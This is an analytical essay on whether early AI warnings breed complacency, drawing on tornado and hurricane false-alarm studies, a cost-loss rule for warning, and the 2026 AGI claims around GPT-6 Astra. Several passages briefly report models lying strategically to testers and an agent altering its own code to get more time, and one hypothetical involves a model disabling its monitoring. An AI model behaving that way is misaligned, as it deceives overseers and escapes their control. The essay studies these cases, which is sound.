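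*A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) reports that researchers who rarely agreed with one another thought Lemoine was wrong. Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts" and said that such models only predict patterns in human writing. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside.

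Researchers disagreed about who was to blame for Lemoine's mistake. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the episode "a wake-up call" about how easily people confuse intelligence with consciousness, but didn't think his company had contributed to the confusion. The linguist Emily Bender thought it had, because companies like OpenAI promoted language models as a path to AGI. Four months before Lemoine's story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted that large language models "may be slightly conscious".

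### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *The Lemoine Effect*, use the episode to explain why a warning shot may not wake people up. They say the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it. People then learn not to take the concern seriously, which makes it hard to raise again even when the technology has improved.

They list several warning signs from recent years that they say had no effect:

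- Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, obtaining nuclear codes and turning people against one another.
- OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude lied strategically to the people using and testing them.
- The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, tried to change its own code to get more time for its assignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these were small incidents involving weak systems, and that nobody knows whether the models were really being deceptive or acting out the role of a rogue AI. They complain that people once said such events would count as warnings, and then "the world has done nothing in response". They compare the process to a line that is supposed to be bright red but is a dull reddish-brown when AI systems first cross it, and that companies and governments get used to ignoring as it slowly turns redder.

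The list shows that mild warnings didn't produce a large public response. It is weaker evidence for the Lemoine effect, since people may have ignored these incidents simply because they did no harm. To support the effect, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that people took the later incidents less seriously because they had dismissed earlier ones.

### Whether the first alarm was too early, and rightly dismissed

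The first alarm is likely to be early because it comes from whoever most overestimates AI's current level. Suppose a concern is justified once AI reaches 100 points on some scale, and a thousand people each misjudge the current level by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest overestimate will typically be about 32 points, so the first alarm will come when the true level is about 68. With only ten people, it would come at about 85. The first alarm therefore tends to come earlier as more people watch AI.

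First alarms are not always premature. If the same thousand people share a bias that makes them underestimate AI by another 40 points, the first alarm will come at about 108, which is too late. Yudkowsky's own stories about Fermi and the Wright brothers describe this kind of error. Lemoine also wasn't clearly the first to raise this concern, since Sutskever had already suggested a weaker version of it without losing his job.

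Critics had good reason to dismiss Lemoine's confident claim, which went far beyond his evidence. They had less reason to dismiss the cautious statement in his internal report that nobody could answer the question definitively. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position. Their best guess is that neither LaMDA nor the models of 2025 were conscious, but they add that nobody really knows.

The reasons critics give also matter for how later systems are judged. The argument that LaMDA can't be sentient because it only predicts patterns in text applies to every future language model, however capable. But if critics reject LaMDA's transcript because the questions were leading, better evidence could still change their verdict. The first kind of argument seems much more likely to produce the effect that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Sourbut's criticism of Gato was of the second kind.

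### What happened to AI consciousness as a subject

The most important part of the Lemoine effect is the claim that dismissing a concern makes it harder to raise. AI consciousness, the subject that gave the effect its name, doesn't support this claim well. By 2026, it was a matter of company policy. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that Anthropic had banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models and said it was highly uncertain whether they have moral status. A caption that Fortune later added to Prater's *Google's AI chatbot—sentient and similar to 'a kid that happened to know physics'* (2022) says that many other people have also since become convinced that chatbots are conscious.

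Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has become the best-known opponent of this trend. He says that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he considers protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. He takes the subject seriously enough to warn about it, which suggests that he doesn't expect everyone to dismiss it.

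Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the companies' behaviour less favourably. They quote the instructions for Claude Opus 4 to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and OpenAI's April 2025 rules for ChatGPT not to make confident claims either way or raise the subject unprompted. To them, this shows companies suppressing what models say without doing anything about the underlying reality. The criticism has some force, since a model trained to be noncommittal can't give useful testimony about itself. But a company that thought the question had been settled in 2022 would presumably have told its models to deny being conscious.

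The subject's revival doesn't disprove the effect either, because models improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, and the discussion might have become serious sooner if Lemoine had never spoken. Anthropic's ban also covers only extreme cases, so a concern can be respectable and still change little. The history does rule out the strong version of the claim, that a premature alarm permanently ends serious discussion of a subject.

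### The case for speaking early

Grace's account of how concern spreads suggests that an early claim might even make a subject easier to discuss, because later speakers can sound moderate compared with the first. After Lemoine, someone who said only that the question deserved study no longer held the most extreme position. His story also gave others a concrete case to examine. The philosophers Benjamin Curtis and Julian Savulescu wrote about LaMDA while Lemoine was still on leave, and Gorr, in *AI & Human Interaction*, asked what such claims can teach us.

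These examples show that the claim attracted serious attention, but not that it improved the later debate. Much of the attention also had other causes. Kahn thinks the story was bigger news because Google had already forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its Ethical AI team.

The LaMDA dispute could have increased public discussion while making the people with the best access to new models less willing to speak. A philosopher could write about LaMDA at little personal risk, but a Google employee had just seen a colleague lose his job. Although Google's complaint was partly about confidentiality, other employees could still have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

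Reactions to claims of consciousness may also be a poor guide to how people will treat warnings about danger. Consciousness has no agreed test, so a better model doesn't necessarily provide better evidence of it. But researchers can test directly whether a model deceives people or evades its limits, and can repeat the test on each new model. That should make it easier to reverse an early dismissal of a warning, if people are still willing to look at the results. Studies of weather warnings can measure more directly how much that willingness declines, because false alarms are common and the outcome is soon known.

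## Weather warnings, false alarms and when a warning is justified

Lim, Liu and Egnoto note in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) that about three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no confirmed tornado touches down in the area and period the warning covers. This high rate makes tornado warnings useful for studying the false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved wrong.

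### Tornado warnings and casualties

The false-alarm ratio is the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. If forecasters warn a county 20 times and a tornado appears after five of the warnings, the ratio is 75%. The ratio varies across the country, and Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to test whether false alarms affect casualties. They used a regression to compare casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with high and low ratios, controlling for other influences such as a tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came.

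Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The result held under several definitions of the local area and the period. False alarms mattered about as much as the length of advance warning, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had since set a higher threshold for warning.

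Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties but not on who had taken shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues studied behaviour more directly by interviewing 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. They estimated that each increase of ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio reduced the odds that a resident had taken any protective action by about 18%.

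The residents had hardly noticed the false alarms. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and these ratings didn't predict who had acted. People may learn from false alarms without keeping count of them, or counties with many false alarms may differ from others in some way the researchers didn't measure. The survey's response rate was also only 11%.

Lim and colleagues found no such effect in surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. The false-alarm ratio in the respondents' counties averaged about 87%, but they guessed 39%. The true ratio didn't predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. Most reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, while 38% said they would second-guess it. These answers are weak evidence of what people would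 do, and some respondents agreed with both statements.

### Hurricanes and sirens

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost the same coastal evacuation for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents of two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times.

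Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise doesn't prove that the first false alarm did no harm. The reasons people gave are better evidence. About a fifth said they wouldn't leave for the next hurricane, but only a few of them mentioned false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed put for both storms. Dow concluded that false alarms played only a minor role.

However, residents had little faith in officials. Between 6% and 8% named the governor's office as the most reliable source of information, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel, a television network. Dow thinks officials had lost credibility, but she and Cutter surveyed people only after both storms, so trust may have been just as low before them.

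Other reports are less reassuring. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a 2020 review, cites many accounts of people who died in hurricanes, wildfires and mudslides after several false alarms had made them less willing to evacuate again. In Carnation, Washington, a dam's warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she added that waiting was "probably not the right decision".

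### Experiments with unreliable forecasts

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to manage a town's roads over 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer advised students when to salt, and the researchers varied the chance of freezing needed to trigger that advice. Some students also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage.

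*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the results for the 354 students in the analysis. The costs are nightly averages, calculated from the chance of freezing.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Share of its warnings that were false | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
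| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students made their worst decisions when false alarms were most common. But raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30%, which removed some false alarms, made no significant difference to their decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the percentage made them follow the advice more often and, at the 20% threshold, saved about $59 a night. More than half the warnings were false in every group, so the experiment can't show how people treat a source that is usually right.

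*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger test of this kind on members of the British public. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants saw a forecast and decided how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. The researchers randomly gave some of them forecasts that raised a false alarm in about 47% of seasons, compared with 14% for people with accurate forecasts.

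When a new warning came, people who had experienced more false alarms offered less for protection, while those whose forecasts had often missed extreme seasons offered more. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability, which people still took into account however accurate their past forecasts had been.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured, because a small change in behaviour can cause a large change in deaths. Suppose 90% of people shelter from a tornado and everyone it kills is among the other 10%. If false alarms reduce sheltering to 88%, the exposed group grows from 10% to 12%, and deaths rise by 20%. That increase is within Simmons and Sutter's range, but a survey the size of Dow and Cutter's could easily miss the two-point drop in sheltering.

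Local history is another possible explanation. Simmons and Sutter found their effect using recent, nearby false alarms, and Carnation's residents had heard repeated false alarms from the same siren. But Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out that places with many false alarms may also have poorer housing or a different level of risk, so comparing places can exaggerate or hide the effect. Their experiment avoids this problem and still finds an effect, though participants risked only part of a payout rather than their homes or lives.

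It also matters whether a mistaken warning looks like a near miss. Hurricanes Bertha and Fran struck North Carolina and brought damaging winds to South Carolina, whereas a tornado that never forms may leave nothing to see. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed, while 35% described a warning given without good reason.

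Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, says that people who understand the reason for a false alarm usually respond just as well to the next warning. Television viewers could see the reason when they watched a hurricane turn north, but Trainor and colleagues found that no official system tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why.

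The false-alarm effect is therefore probably real but small for most people. Anyone deciding whether to give a warning should weigh it against the harm that staying silent could do.

### The rule for giving a warning

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use Aesop's fable to explain the standard rule. Let *p* be the probability that a wolf is near, *C* the cost to the villagers of running to help, and *L* the loss they avoid by coming if the wolf is real. If the boy stays silent, the villagers can expect to lose *pL*. If he cries wolf and they come, they lose *C*. He should therefore cry wolf when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

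*p* > *C*/*L*.

Roulston and Smith suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond to a call, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding therefore costs $60 (*C*) and an attack would cost $600 (*L*), so the boy should call out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he always called at a chance just above that, he would be wrong about nine times in ten but would still save the village money.

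Volcano warnings can be worthwhile even when many of them are false alarms. The 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan killed 63 people. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting program on earlier seismic records from the mountain. They estimate that closing the summit whenever the program gave an alert would have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. They knew about the eruption when they ran the program, and their estimate assumes that people would have obeyed the last alert as readily as the first.

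Aesop's villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. To allow for this, let *K* be the cost of the credibility that a false alarm destroys. Giving a warning now costs *C*, plus *K* if the danger doesn't appear, which has probability 1 − *p*. The warning is worth giving when

*pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*C* + *K*)/(*L* + *K*).

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 100, the threshold depends on *K* as follows.

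| Credibility cost *K* | Warn when the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 100 | 50.5% |

A credibility cost of 10 is only a tenth of the loss at stake, but it makes the threshold ten times higher. When acting costs little, the threshold depends mostly on *K*.

*K* is hard to measure, but it depends on how many real emergencies lie ahead and how much a false alarm weakens people's response to them. Suppose a town will face ten more real emergencies, and a false alarm reduces the share of the loss that people avoid in each by one percentage point. With *L* = 100, that adds one unit of loss per emergency, so *K* is 10. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Ripberger and others which found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service. If failing to warn of a real disaster does another 10 units of damage through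 lost trust, the 10% threshold falls to about 9%.

Roulston and Smith instead model credibility by letting the share of people who comply depend on the threshold, the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning. In their simplest case, every probability is equally common, acting costs almost nothing, and a threshold of *t* persuades a fraction *t* of the public to comply. Warnings then prevent a fraction *t*(1 − *t*²) of all losses. A threshold of 10% prevents about 10% of losses because few people comply, and a threshold of 90% prevents 17% because most disasters happen without a warning. The best threshold is about 58%, which prevents 38%. For a public more tolerant of false alarms and a cost–loss ratio of 1%, they put the best threshold at about 30%.

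These results depend on an assumed link between false alarms and compliance, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood. When LeClerc and Joslyn tested the advice to raise the threshold, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Applying the rule to AI

The same rule can help with warnings about AI, but its inputs are much less certain. Estimates of *p* differ by large factors, and people who agree on *p* can still disagree about whether to warn. With *C* = 1 and *L* = 100, the median answer of 5% in Grace's survey of machine-learning researchers would justify a warning if false alarms did no harm (*K* = 0), but not if *K* = 10.

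*L* also includes only the loss that people would avoid by acting on the warning, so a warning is much easier to justify when people can do something useful in response. If the proposed response would prevent a tenth of the harm, *L* falls from 100 to 10. The threshold then rises from 1% to 10% without a credibility cost, and from 10% to 55% with *K* = 10.

Even a loss as large as human extinction doesn't justify an alarm at every probability, however small. A larger *L* also makes credibility more valuable, because the same danger may arrive later, when a false alarm has left fewer people listening. This is the worry behind the Lemoine effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger comes later, and a false alarm now would reduce the share of the loss that people then avoid by 20 percentage points. *K* is then a tenth of *L*, and the threshold can't fall below about 9%, however large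 *L* is. If the reduction is only two points, the minimum is about 1%.

The weather studies suggest that a single false alarm does fairly little damage to trust. But forecasters are right often enough to regain it, while someone warning of a catastrophe that can happen only once has no earlier successes to point to.

Weather forecasters can also check their probabilities against the record. If it rains on about 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance, their forecasts are well calibrated. In the Ontake study, the program gave an alert whenever its score passed 0.8, but only about one alert in 41 came before an eruption, so a score of 0.8 didn't mean an 80% chance. The researchers could discover this only because they had a record of eruptions. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. People can build one for smaller events, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did with their Olympiad forecasts,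 but skill at predicting those may not carry over to catastrophes.

### Graded warnings

Warnings about AI can have levels between silence and a full alarm. The US National Weather Service grades its tornado warnings and reserves the term "tornado emergency" for the most dangerous storms. A milder warning calls for a less demanding response and probably damages credibility less if nothing happens. The table gives an example with invented figures.

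| Response the warning asks for | *C* | *L* | *K* | Best choice when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety tests | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 | 3% to 16% |
| Delaying a model's release | 1 | 50 | 5 | 16% to 52% |
| Halting development | 20 | 100 | 20 | above 52% |

Each boundary comes from applying the rule to the extra costs and benefits of the stronger response. Moving from tests to a delay adds 0.9 to *C*, 30 to *L* and 4.5 to *K*, so the boundary is 5.4/34.5, or about 16%. Two people who put the probability at 5% and 12% would both ask for more tests, so they wouldn't need to settle their disagreement first.

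### Why a warning should include a probability and a test

Stating a probability reduces *K* because a single non-event is then only weak evidence of whether the speaker is reliable. Suppose a listener doesn't know whether a forecaster is reliable or an alarmist whose predicted dangers appear only 1% of the time. If a reliable forecaster's unqualified predictions come true 90% of the time, a false alarm is about ten times as likely with an alarmist as with a reliable forecaster. If the forecaster instead gives a 10% chance, nothing happens after 90% of a reliable forecaster's warnings and 99% of an alarmist's, so one non-event is only 1.1 times as likely with an alarmist. Twenty non-events in a row are nearly seven times as likely with an alarmist, so someone who keeps exaggerating will still lose credibility.

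People don't always take in the probability in a warning. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, as if he had said a wolf was certain. A low probability can also discourage people from acting when they should. In earlier versions of the road-salting experiment, LeClerc found that people who saw a 17% to 23% chance of freezing salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the better choice. It therefore seems wise to give a recommendation along with the probability, and to explain why even a small chance justifies it.

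A stated test specifies what should happen, by when and who will judge. For example, a researcher might give a 10% chance that outside evaluators will catch a model disabling its own monitoring during a test within the next year. If that doesn't happen, everyone can agree that it didn't, and the researcher can explain what was wrong with the forecast. Mackie's note suggests that such explanations help keep people responsive to the next warning.

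A vague claim, such as "AI could soon become dangerous", can't be scored. It gives no date, event or probability, so no outcome would show whether the speaker was right or wrong. It can still damage the speaker's credibility, because listeners will assume a date and remember a false alarm when that date passes. Claims that AGI has arrived have the same weakness unless people agree on a test beforehand.

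## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that general intelligence has arrived

In September 2026, two AI industry leaders announced that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test that would show it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing for reporters on 3 September, the day the company released GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reprints the full post, in which Huang also congratulates OpenAI and says that another 400,000 Nvidia chips will come online next.

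### Earlier announcements

The term AGI became popular around 2000 among researchers who thought their field, with projects like Deep Blue, had become too narrow, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* By 2023, language models could do enough different things that some people applied the term to them. Microsoft researchers wrote that year that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI". In October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI already existed. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, accused them of redefining AGI as whatever AI systems could already do.

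Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that serious people also announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026. Huang did so in March 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* At the time, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts Huang's September post as his third declaration of AGI and points out that it didn't mention this standard. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told Roytburg that Astra might in theory be able to build such a company, but that this would stay hypothetical until somebody saw it happen.

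### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman was more careful than Huang. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

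According to Fortune (2026), he also said that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. If so, its arrival could not have served as a fire alarm, because there was no day when everyone could see that it had happened.

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), from AGI Society, a group that promotes AGI research, notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using one of OpenAI's definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". This definition is too vague to test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it meant, what the systems had to be smarter at, and what tools they could use. OpenAI's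 charter has a different definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

OpenAI's launch posts did not use the term AGI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", while also saying that AGI was "sort of" here.

### Astra against the tests researchers have proposed

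Brockman and Huang hadn't offered a test, so AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. The evidence on Astra covers only some of those tests.

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's Imitation Game | Hold a conversation as a human would | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Only from earlier GPT models |
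| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 57.2%, using tools |

Astra also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents. These results are uneven, though a score below 100% doesn't necessarily mean a system is below human level. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra's gain over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was modest. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40 minutes.

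Other proposed tests require physical tasks. In the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A language model can't attempt this without a robot. Many people dropped physical tasks from their definition of general intelligence when robots fell behind other AI, so whether Astra "failed" the coffee test depends on whether one uses an older or a newer definition.

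AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal model, not Astra, found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. A company with one model that excels at mathematics and another that excels at office work doesn't yet have a general system.

### Why Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 was the best evidence for the claim, because it tests whether a system can learn something new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the test's games, which come without instructions. A player has to explore, figure out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan a series of moves. People can solve all of the games.

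ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each position to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit within the model's input limit.

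| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping the earlier reasoning improved Astra's score more than any increase in reasoning effort. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper, with the best score costing $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best score in the standard harness.

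The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so its score is better for comparing models. The adapter score shows what Astra can do with the software its developer built for it, which is closer to how customers use it. The higher score is more relevant to anyone worried about dangerous abilities, since people who want to misuse a model will use whatever software works best.

Many reports mixed the two up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already shown how much the harness mattered. If those settings also tripled Sol's 7.8%, Sol would score about 23%, so Astra's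 gain is very large either way.

ARC Prize calls this a "step-function change" in what the leading models can do, but the test may make progress look more abrupt than it is. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. A small improvement in a model's ability to work out the rules may therefore raise its score from almost zero to almost full marks.

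Later scores fit this pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October 2026 and a smaller model from the company Thinking Machines at 2.6% in November. On the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, the two were about ten points apart, at 91.3% and 81.7%. Differences in harness could explain part of the gap. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97%, so Astra's rivals had matched it within about ten weeks.

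ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of the real world has neither. But it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Astra hadn't done that, so it did not meet a condition ARC Prize considers necessary for AGI.

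### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a broader test. Their bet, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, and they agree that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as near the limits of the most capable people. The table groups the tasks in the order they appear in the bet.

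| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
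| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The bet has rules that most AGI claims lack. A panel that both men accept will decide the result. AI can't use a completely separate system for each task, and each task should take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. If AI manages eight tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking.

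However, the pass mark is very high. A system that completed all six tasks in the first two rows would still need at least two from the last row, and hardly any human could pass. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which seems right. Passing the test would be strong evidence that a system is as general as an ordinary adult, but failing it would be little evidence that it isn't.

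Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". As an example, he said he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. The example is less convincing than his conclusion, because GPT-5.6 was the model before Astra and moving playlists isn't one of the ten tasks. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is relevant to the video-game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, on proofs, but neither would be enough. Marcus and Brundage's clarification of the proof task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

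### Testing AI on an ordinary job

A researcher at Epoch AI tested AI systems on more ordinary work, using tasks from their own job. The tasks mattered to the job but were likely to be hard for AI because they called for long-range planning, creativity or taste. The researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get AI systems to do it without help, then looked at where they fell short and forecast when the results would be good enough to use. This test is closer to OpenAI's charter definition than writing an Oscar-level screenplay is, though a single job can't represent most economically valuable work. The researcher also acknowledges that more effort could have got better results from the models.

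### Whether AGI is here, and who gains from saying so

Forrester's case that AGI has arrived depends on a modest definition of the term, under which a system can be general without being outstanding. On this view, critics who demand prize-winning screenplays have raised the standard. Kokotajlo made a similar argument when he called Gato a "sub-human-level AGI". By this definition, AGI probably arrived before Astra, and its arrival doesn't imply that anything dramatic will follow.

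Those who say AGI hasn't arrived mostly want a system without obvious gaps. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he fully expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Marcus still uses a definition he wrote in 2023, which requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. He replied to Huang within hours that the post gave "no evidence and no definitions".

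Toner thinks the argument can't be settled because AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, the word pointed people in roughly the right direction. But AI then became far better at some things than others, so instead of meeting all the definitions at about the same time, it has met some and may be years from meeting the rest. One person can now use "AGI" to mean a model from 2025 with access to tools, while another uses it to mean AI that could run a civilisation without people.

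Toner suggests naming the milestone that matters and explaining why. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI that could do without people because it no longer needs them to supply its energy and chips. Her approach seems the most useful for judging danger, because people who accept Forrester's argument and people who accept Walsh's could still agree on whether either milestone had been reached.

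Several of the people involved had money at stake. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and will earn revenue from the 400,000 chips Huang mentioned. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built the data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". Walsh says OpenAI has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. On the other side, Marcus has a bet on the outcome and publishes a newsletter that depends on paying readers, though he has far less money at stake. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a good reason to prefer a test that neither side controls.

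On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a warning that applied whether or not Astra was AGI. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

### How investors and the public reacted

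Polls about the AGI claims themselves are hard to find. Huang's post had more than 10 million views by the next morning, but view counts don't show how many people believed it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of September that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but by then they had many other reasons to worry.

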